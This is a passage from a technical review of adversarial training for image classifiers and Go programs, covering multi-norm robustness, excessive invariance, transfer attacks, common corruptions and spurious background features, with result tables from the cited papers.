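| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worse loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over to the other norm, but only in part and very unevenly. ℓ∞ training raised ℓ1 robustness from zero to 16.4%, and ℓ1 training raised ℓ∞ robustness to 53.4%. These results don't show that failures moved, since the undefended network failed on every image to begin with. (It also could not have done any worse, so the test would have missed a loss at these budgets.)

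If the norms did not conflict, one network could at best match the two specialists and correctly classify 66.2% of images under both attacks. The best network fell 5.1 points short. The two networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the difficulty seems to be generalising to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features robust to both attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggested that restarting the attacks from new random points might lower these accuracies, although Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

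On MNIST, the results were worse. Networks trained and tested on a single attack type reached 91.1% accuracy for ℓ∞, 78.5% for ℓ1 and 71.8% for ℓ2, but no network classified more than 52.4% of digits correctly under all three attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks also hardly helped against attacks in the other norms. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 12.1% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 12.4% for the undefended network.

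The ℓ∞ specialist appeared to have 66.9% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, but a gradient-free attack reduced it to 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the network's first layer, which responds strongly to a pixel only when its value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise them past that threshold. An ℓ1 attacker can, but the layer's response is nearly flat below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to raise. A network can therefore be robust in one norm and still mask gradients in another.

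A model trained against two attacks separately can also be vulnerable to mixtures of them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could use either one. When the attacker combined a partial rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such a mixture is no more effective than a single attack against a linear classifier, and networks are often close to linear near the data.

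### Recent training against several norms

Many published models still have the cross-norm weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that their accuracy in the worst norm was, on average, 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

Several newer methods give each norm its own copy of some or all of the weights. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network per norm and periodically averages the copies. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) starts with two networks, one trained against ℓ1 attacks and the other against ℓ∞ attacks, and finds a curve between them in the space of possible weights along which every point is a working network. Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks was highest near the corresponding ends of the curve, and ℓ2 robustness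 was highest in between. The final network has four versions of its three most sensitive layers, taken from different points on the curve, and a small router picks which version of each layer to use for each input.

*S2O* (2026) instead keeps a single set of weights and extends an existing multi-norm method with a penalty on correlations between those weights. The table gives the two 2026 papers' best results on small images. "All three" is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack.

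| Dataset and method | Budgets (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, S2O | 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 87.1% | 59.9% | 65.3% | 73.6% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, S2O | 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 74.9% | 52.6% | 37.6% | 43.4% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% | 18.2% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, Zhang and Wang's network had 73.6% clean accuracy and classified 39.7% of images correctly under all three attacks. On the full ImageNet, *RAMP* (2024) had reached 29.1% under attack, the best result at the time.

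In every row, the accuracy under all three attacks is close to the accuracy under the hardest one, so an image that survives the hardest attack usually survives the others too. Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same overlap in 2019. Some images seem to be difficult to defend in any norm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defending one norm moves the errors to other images in another norm.

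It is harder to say how much of the loss comes from covering several norms. With the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, the S2O network has 43.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 74.9% clean accuracy. In the earlier comparison with HAT, ordinary ℓ∞ training gave 47.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and 83.5% clean. Covering two more norms may therefore lose about four points of ℓ∞ robustness and nine points of clean accuracy, though the networks may not be comparable. The loss that remains is much larger. Of the images it classifies correctly when clean, the S2O network misclassifies half under at least one of the three attacks, and Zhang and Wang's CIFAR-100 network misclassifies about two thirds.

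The gains from recent methods are modest. S2O improved on the method it builds on by 0.8 and 0.4 points under all three attacks. Zhang and Wang's network outperformed the strongest competing method by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100. Their result suggests that defending against different norms places conflicting demands on the same weights, but the extra layers may also have helped by making the network larger.

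### When the true class changes but the answer does not

All of these tests assume that the attack does not change the true class. They therefore miss excessive invariance, in which a network keeps its prediction even though the true class has changed. Jacobsen found this failure more often in robust networks, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues followed up in 2020 with a study of human labels in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

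The researchers started with 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to look more like that image, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 in one version and 0.4 in another (ℓ∞ limits). A third version changed as few pixels as possible, typically about 25. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

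Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half unmodified, and agreed almost perfectly on the unmodified ones. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3, 37% at 0.4, and 55% when it changed few pixels. Editing by hand succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. All three classify 99% of ordinary test digits correctly.

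| Network | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | ℓ∞ change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks, budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks, budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network was already poor at this task under ℓ∞ changes, so robust training didn't create the fault. But it made it much worse, which no result on cross-norm robustness in this section shows so clearly. (The figures for a change of 0.3 rest on few images, since people rarely changed their answer at that budget.)

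A mathematical guarantee didn't prevent these failures either. The researchers tested a network with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On all 100 images the program made with that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but its definition of a correct answer is the original label, even when people no longer see that digit.

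### Whether a smaller budget avoids the problem

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an input x a different true class. Suppose a network classifies x correctly and keeps the same answer for every change up to a budget ε. If ε is larger than ε*(x), some input within the budget has a different true class, and the network must misclassify it, however it was trained. For example, if a change of 0.35 turns a digit 3 into a 5, a network that answers 3 for every change up to 0.4 will misclassify that 5.

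A smaller budget, or a different one for each input, can keep ε below ε*(x), and then the argument no longer implies any errors. For photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is probably small enough in most cases. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably fooled people, which is not far below the 32/255 that Crawford and colleagues' attacks needed.

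MMA and moderate-margin training already vary the perturbation budget, and Wang and colleagues list other methods that weaken the attack to protect clean accuracy. But MMA and moderate-margin training set the budget according to the network's own boundary, not ε*(x), the distance at which people see a new class. The budget may stay below ε*(x) in practice, but neither method guarantees that.

A small budget also leaves the network exposed to large changes to an image that don't affect what it shows. In one ImageNet example, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is almost invisible. No single ℓ2 budget can require the network both to ignore the noise and to notice the pineapple. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show that a perfect measure of distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because if images of the same class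 were always closer to each other than to images of another class, one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

The MNIST experiments also suggest that smaller budgets do not fully solve the problem. In a series of networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget grew, and even networks with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The altered digits lay outside those smaller budgets, so these errors do not follow from the argument above. Training had made the networks too insensitive to changes well beyond the range it covered, although robustness to ordinary attacks does not usually extend that far.

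Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains few such images. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, and some patterns predict the class in this dataset without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it survives ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

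This is the best evidence so far that robust training can move failures, but it comes from one very simple dataset, MNIST. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone could train networks to withstand large changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear on photographs once stronger defences existed.

### Attacks made with robust networks

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can attack a different one and hope that the altered images fool both. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how adversarial training affects this kind of transfer in *Defense That Attacks*. They assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 network designs. For the main experiment, they attacked small versions of four designs and tested the altered images on eight larger networks, using 2,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table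 gives the average accuracy of the target networks, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Network used to make the attack | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made with robust networks transferred better to both robust and non-robust targets, and the difference was much larger for robust targets. The pattern held between convolutional networks and vision transformers as well as within each family.

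Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. This fits the feature experiments, in which attacks on one network's quirks hardly transferred to other networks and adversarial training removed many of those quirks. An attacker who can no longer exploit them has to alter patterns in the data that other networks also use.

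Awad and colleagues describe this as a security paradox, because defending one network gives attackers a better tool against others. That concern is real, but it doesn't mean the defended network has become easier to attack directly. The budget of 16/255 is also twice the 8/255 common for small images and four times the 4/255 that Zhang and Wang used on ImageNet-100. According to work cited by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is itself an ImageNet class. Some of the transferred "errors" may therefore be reasonable responses to images that have partly changed class.

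### Go programs that lose to new versions of an old attack

Defences can also fail outside image classification, for example in the board game Go, where players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported a program that beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, which leads the opponent to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacking program won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to defeat several leading Go programs without a computer's help.

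Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the cyclic attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. They trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, "visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

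| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
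| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the new cyclic attack's win rate against it fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Some attacks that worked against a defender with little search failed almost completely once it searched more. But attackers often took little computing power to train. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of what had gone into the defender it beat. No published result since then appears to show a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

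The attacker plays a whole game of legal moves instead of making a small perturbation, so the attack has no budget, norm or distance to a decision boundary. The case shows that a program can learn to stop a known attack and still lose to a new one, but it isn't evidence of what adversarial training does to an image classifier's margins.

Even then, most of the failures resembled the earlier ones. The gift attack was new, but KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that the separately trained attack and the one on the vision transformer were still cyclic. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings in their training, but not rings in general.

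## Corruptions, new environments and misleading correlations

Most of the unusual images a classifier receives arise without an attacker, because the camera was noisy, the day was foggy, or a familiar animal stood in an unfamiliar place. If adversarial training improves a classifier in general, it should reduce errors on such images, but if it moves the failures, some of these images should become harder to classify.

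### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Researchers often test robustness to "common corruptions" with CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. ImageNet-C is the equivalent for ImageNet.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. They also trained two networks without attacks. For one, they filtered every image to remove the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. For the other, they used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, but left out brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

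| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Adversarial | Filtered | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
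| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under noise and some kinds of blur, made almost no difference under motion blur, and lowered accuracy in fog by 17 points. Part of the loss in fog arose because the robust network was already 9 points less accurate on clean images. Relative to its own clean accuracy, the robust network lost 15 points in fog, while the standard network lost 6. Fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions where the robust network lost more by this measure. Under contrast changes, it lost 10 points and the standard network lost 14. However, Yin and colleagues cite a test by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

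The robust network had higher average accuracy but was 8% worse on a common benchmark score, which divides the error rate on each corruption by the standard network's error rate before averaging. The standard network makes few errors in fog or bright light, so extra errors there have a large effect on the score.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Noise and many kinds of blur mainly alter fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training increases a network's margins most at high frequencies. If it teaches the network to ignore those frequencies, the network must rely more on low ones. When Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to test images, the standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to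 the lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings in 2019.

The filtered network is the best evidence for this account. It was trained without attacks, yet its accuracy also rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast.

But the account fails a further test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network. They suggest that natural images hold so much information in low frequencies that a network can't simply learn to ignore them. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of an image.

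AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including noise, fog and contrast. A network can therefore gain accuracy on noise without losing it on fog, so the loss on fog after adversarial training seems to come from that training rather than from a general limit.

On other datasets, adversarial training did worse. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on images with added fog or altered contrast. Robust networks also did worse on a corrupted version of MNIST.

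### Smaller budgets

Many early tests used published models trained to resist fairly large attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tried smaller perturbation budgets. Their standard ResNet-18 averaged about 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%.

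The next table shows their results for ℓ2 training.

| ℓ2 budget in training | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

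A budget of 0.1, a fifth of the standard ℓ2 budget, gave the best average. Kireev and colleagues chose it using the test corruptions, but choosing with four other corruptions gave the same budget.

With this budget, clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 95.1% to 93.6%, but accuracy fell by 11 points in fog and 13 under contrast changes. A general loss of accuracy can't explain this difference, so the failures moved. Kireev and colleagues report that ℓ2 training helped with every type of corruption, but their types are four broad groups, and the group averages hide the losses on fog and contrast.

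It is surprising that such a small budget helps at all, because the corrupted images lie at average ℓ2 distances of about 0.4 to 13 from the originals, depending on the corruption and its strength. A margin slightly above 0.1 guarantees nothing about them. Kireev and colleagues compare adversarial training with training on Gaussian noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves almost every image by about 2.8, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. It did best near the noise level it had trained on and worse at lower and higher levels. Adversarial training covers every change within the budget and did not have this problem. This explains why it generalises better than naive noise training, but not why it also helps against changes much larger than the budget.

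Other methods did better on average. Adding Gaussian noise to only half of the training images gave 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, though Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. AugMix, which combines several image edits, reached 86.6%. On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while AugMix reached 52.3%. Combining AugMix with a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's hidden layers raised accuracy to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on ImageNet-100. Adversarial training with a small budget therefore seems most useful as an addition to other methods.

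The loss in fog is also partly avoidable. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images with separate normalisation layers and uses only the clean layers at test time. It reached 88.2% accuracy in fog and averaged 82.9%, but still lost 8 points under contrast changes.

### Architecture and pre-training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined which design choices help a robust network withstand perturbations it did not see in training. It fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on each of six small datasets, using two training methods (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning procedures. All the training attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The tests covered 11 common corruptions and 12 attacks in three norms.

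The best model was a large convolutional network, pre-trained on labelled images and fine-tuned in full with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the datasets, with equal weight given to clean images, each attack norm and common corruptions. On two datasets, the best models exceeded 80% in all five categories. Convolutional networks did best on every dataset, despite the recent interest in transformers.

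The study also measured how closely model rankings matched across the five categories. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones, so a large network's result in one category is a better predictor of its results in the others.

This doesn't show that robust training helps with corruptions, because the study had no comparison with standard fine-tuning. A model with better features could do well in all five categories however it was trained. Averaging results over the 11 corruptions would also hide worse performance on fog if performance on noise improved.

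### New photographs and new recordings

A corrupted image is an edited copy of a test image, whereas a natural distribution shift involves new data, such as photographs from other places or recordings from other microphones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many ImageNet models on both kinds of test. After allowing for differences in ordinary accuracy, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Attempts to improve robustness usually failed on the natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped with several of them.

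Kireev and colleagues' results a year later are consistent with this conclusion. They tested their ImageNet-100 models on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and ImageNet-R, which shows objects in other renditions. Standard training gave 5.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 33.2% on ImageNet-R, and ℓ2 adversarial training gave 5.5% and 33.2%, so its small gain on corruptions did not extend to these datasets.

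*A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites 2021 work by Laugros and colleagues that qualifies the verdict. They found a much stronger link between synthetic and natural robustness when the synthetic tests covered a broad range of changes. A benchmark limited to noise and blur may therefore be a poor guide to natural robustness, even if a broader one is useful. The finding concerns how well a set of tests predicts natural robustness, and doesn't show that adversarial training provides it.

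More direct evidence comes from sound classification. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained models on recordings focused on individual birds and tested them on soundscapes from passive microphones, where several species may call at once. The recording devices, background noise and surroundings also differed. They measured mean average precision, which scores how well a model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't.

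Training with attacks on the model's output improved this score by up to 10.5% on average, relative to ordinary training. (A relative gain of 10.5% would raise a score of 0.300 to about 0.332.) Training with attacks on the model's internal representation improved it by up to 7.9%. The models also became more robust to attack, and in one test a prototype-based model's robustness score rose from 0.74 to 0.89.

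These gains were measured on unmodified recordings under a real shift, so they are the strongest recent evidence here for the first claim, that robust training improves a classifier generally. But the method also perturbed the network's weights during training, a technique meant to improve generalisation. The comparison model was trained with neither kind of perturbation, so the input attacks may account for only part of the gains. The patterns that stay reliable across environments may also differ between bird sounds and photographs.

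### Core and spurious features

The earlier example of land birds and water birds comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The bird's appearance determines the right answer, so it is a core feature. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the answer in the training data without determining it.

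The distinction between core and spurious features differs from the one between robust and non-robust features. A lake behind a bird is a spurious feature, but it fills much of the picture and may be hard to disguise with a small change. The bird's beak may cover only a few pixels, even though it is a core feature. A method that favours features that are hard to alter could therefore favour the lake over the beak.

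Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The true answer is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. All of them follow normal distributions. Let θ be the model's weights and σ the standard deviation of its error without an attack. An attacker with budget ε can increase the size of any error by ε‖θ‖, so the average squared error under attack is

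σ² + 2√(2/π) · εσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

As in the earlier linear examples, ‖θ‖ is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the length of the weight vector for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

Suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, and the answer equals that feature plus noise of variance 0.01. The spurious feature is a copy of the core feature with extra noise of variance 0.25. The table applies the formula to a model that uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and a model that uses both features equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

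| Attack, budget 1 | Error using the core feature only | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| ℓ1 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| ℓ2 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 1.17 | 0.80 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, an attacker must split the budget between the features if the model uses both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so adding a noisier feature doesn't help. The last row is different because a larger feature needs a smaller weight (0.5/3 = 0.17) to have the same effect on the answer, which gives the attacker less influence.

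The extra protection fails if the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the core one in new data. The error without an attack then rises to 0.57 for the model that uses both features and stays at 0.01 for the other model.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets made the model rely more on the spurious features, but ℓ∞ attacks did so only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. The analysis describes the ideal solution with unlimited data and assumes that each input feature is either core or spurious, while in a photograph the two can overlap.

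### Tests with changed backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for ℓ2 and ten for ℓ∞, with budgets from very small to large. In one test, they compared the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed in people's homes. Robust networks had lower clean accuracy, and their accuracy fell roughly in proportion on ImageNet-C but by more on ObjectNet. The researchers attribute the extra loss to broken correlations, but ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may not be the only cause.

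More controlled tests place the same objects on different backgrounds. One version of ImageNet-9 gives each object a background from another image of the same class, and another version uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second shows how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger drop than the standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

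On Waterbirds, each network's features were kept fixed and only a new final layer was trained. The accuracy gap between images with matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than in the standard network for all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. Because the adversarial training was done on ImageNet, this experiment tests what the features make easy to learn, not what adversarial training on Waterbirds would do.

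A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images from five classes a red tint and most from the other five a green one, then used standard training. When the test images kept their tints, accuracy under attack was higher the more reliably the tint predicted the class. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. A network can therefore have high robust accuracy on test data from the same source while relying on an irrelevant feature.

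The ℓ2 evidence is fairly consistent across tests and network designs, but the ℓ∞ evidence is mixed. Some ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than standard ones, and Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain those cases.

### When robust training reduces the reliance

Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a classification task with labels +1 and −1. The core feature has mean μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature has means μ₂ and −μ₂, but it matches the label in only a share ζ of the training examples. Both features are normally distributed around their means. A feature's separability m is its squared mean divided by its variance, and higher separability makes it easier to classify examples by that feature.

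Without an attack, the best linear classifier gives the spurious feature some relative weight τ. Its accuracy on clean inputs is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign when the spurious feature agrees with the label and a minus sign when it doesn't. If both separabilities are 4 and τ is 0.5, accuracy is 99.6% on matching examples and 81% on mismatched ones. Reducing τ to 0.4 raises the second figure to 87% and barely changes the first. On a balanced test set, even a small change in reliance matters.

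Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes after every step, so Wang and colleagues use two stages. They first fit a classifier to clean data and use its weights to perturb every training input once. They then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data and compare the two classifiers on clean, balanced test data.

A simple calculation suggests why an ℓ∞ perturbation can help. For a linear classifier with positive weights, the perturbation moves both features by the same amount towards the wrong class, so it removes a larger fraction of the feature with the smaller average. In the positive class, the core feature averages μ₁ and the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because the mismatched examples partly cancel the matching ones. The table shows the effect of a perturbation of 0.2.

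| Training data | Core average | Spurious average | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% match, μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 2 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.8 → 0.6 | Should fall |
| 95% match, μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | Should fall |
| 95% match, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | Should rise |

In Wang and colleagues' full solution, accuracy on balanced data followed the same broad pattern, rising in situations like the first two and falling in situations like the third. ℓ2 perturbations produced no consistent gains. Simulations with ordinary adversarial training were consistent with the two-stage results.

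The two papers are compatible because their standard models differ in how much they rely on spurious features. In Moayeri and colleagues' regression, the core features contain all the information about the answer, so without an attack the best model ignores the spurious ones. An attack can only leave that reliance at zero or increase it. In Wang and colleagues' task, the core feature is noisy and the standard classifier already uses the spurious one to compensate, so an attack can either reduce or increase that reliance. Both papers also find that the norm matters, and that ℓ∞ training does the most harm when the spurious feature is the stronger one.

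Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, partly because nobody has a good way to measure separability in photographs. Their result could explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds, but they have not tested it on such networks.

### Reusing a robust network

In transfer learning, engineers train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a new task with labelled examples. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard networks on 12 classification tasks, on object detection and on outlining individual objects. The robust networks consistently matched or outperformed the standard ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

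The robust models were sometimes much less accurate on ImageNet. Among the models released with that work, Moayeri and colleagues report clean accuracy of 75.8% for a standard ResNet-50, 73.2% for a robust version with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 62.8% for one with a budget of 3. Lower accuracy on the original task therefore doesn't mean that the features are less useful elsewhere. Some of what adversarial training discards may be specific to the dataset.

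Moayeri and colleagues took their 20 networks from the same collection. So robust features can work well on average on a new task and still make a network depend more on backgrounds. The new training data don't correct this if they contain the same misleading correlation, as in Waterbirds.

The benefit of robust pre-training also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, when fine-tuning lasted only five passes through the data or changed only the final layer, the three best models had robust pre-training. When it updated the whole network for 50 passes, the best such model ranked ninth, behind models with other kinds of pre-training.

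### When robustness carries over

Whether adversarial training helps on new data depends mostly on how those data differ from the training data. It helps when the change is in patterns the network has been trained to ignore, such as fine noise, but hurts when the change is in patterns the network now depends on more, such as broad contrast or a background that matched the object in the training data. The same network can therefore improve on one shift and get worse on another, and an average over many corruptions may hide both changes.

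The perturbation budget affects how much the network loses in becoming robust. On CIFAR-10, the best budget for corruptions was well below those used to defend against attacks, so training for both kinds of robustness requires a compromise. The norm also matters, but no norm is best throughout. ℓ2 training did slightly better than ℓ∞ training on corruptions but worse when backgrounds changed.

If researchers can identify a likely spurious feature, they can test directly whether a network relies on it by comparing accuracy on examples where the feature matches the label and examples where it doesn't. Clean and robust accuracy on ordinary test data can't replace that comparison, because both may rise when a network uses the spurious feature more.

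## Robustness on unseen data, its cost and its growth with scale

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images, but the resulting robustness does not always extend to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost every training image correctly under an ℓ∞ attack but only 47% of the test images. The network had learned the ordinary task well enough to classify 87% of the test images correctly without an attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and nearly the same for training and test digits.

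Most CIFAR-10 training images seemed to have margins larger than the attack budget, but more than half of the test images did not.

### Robust overfitting

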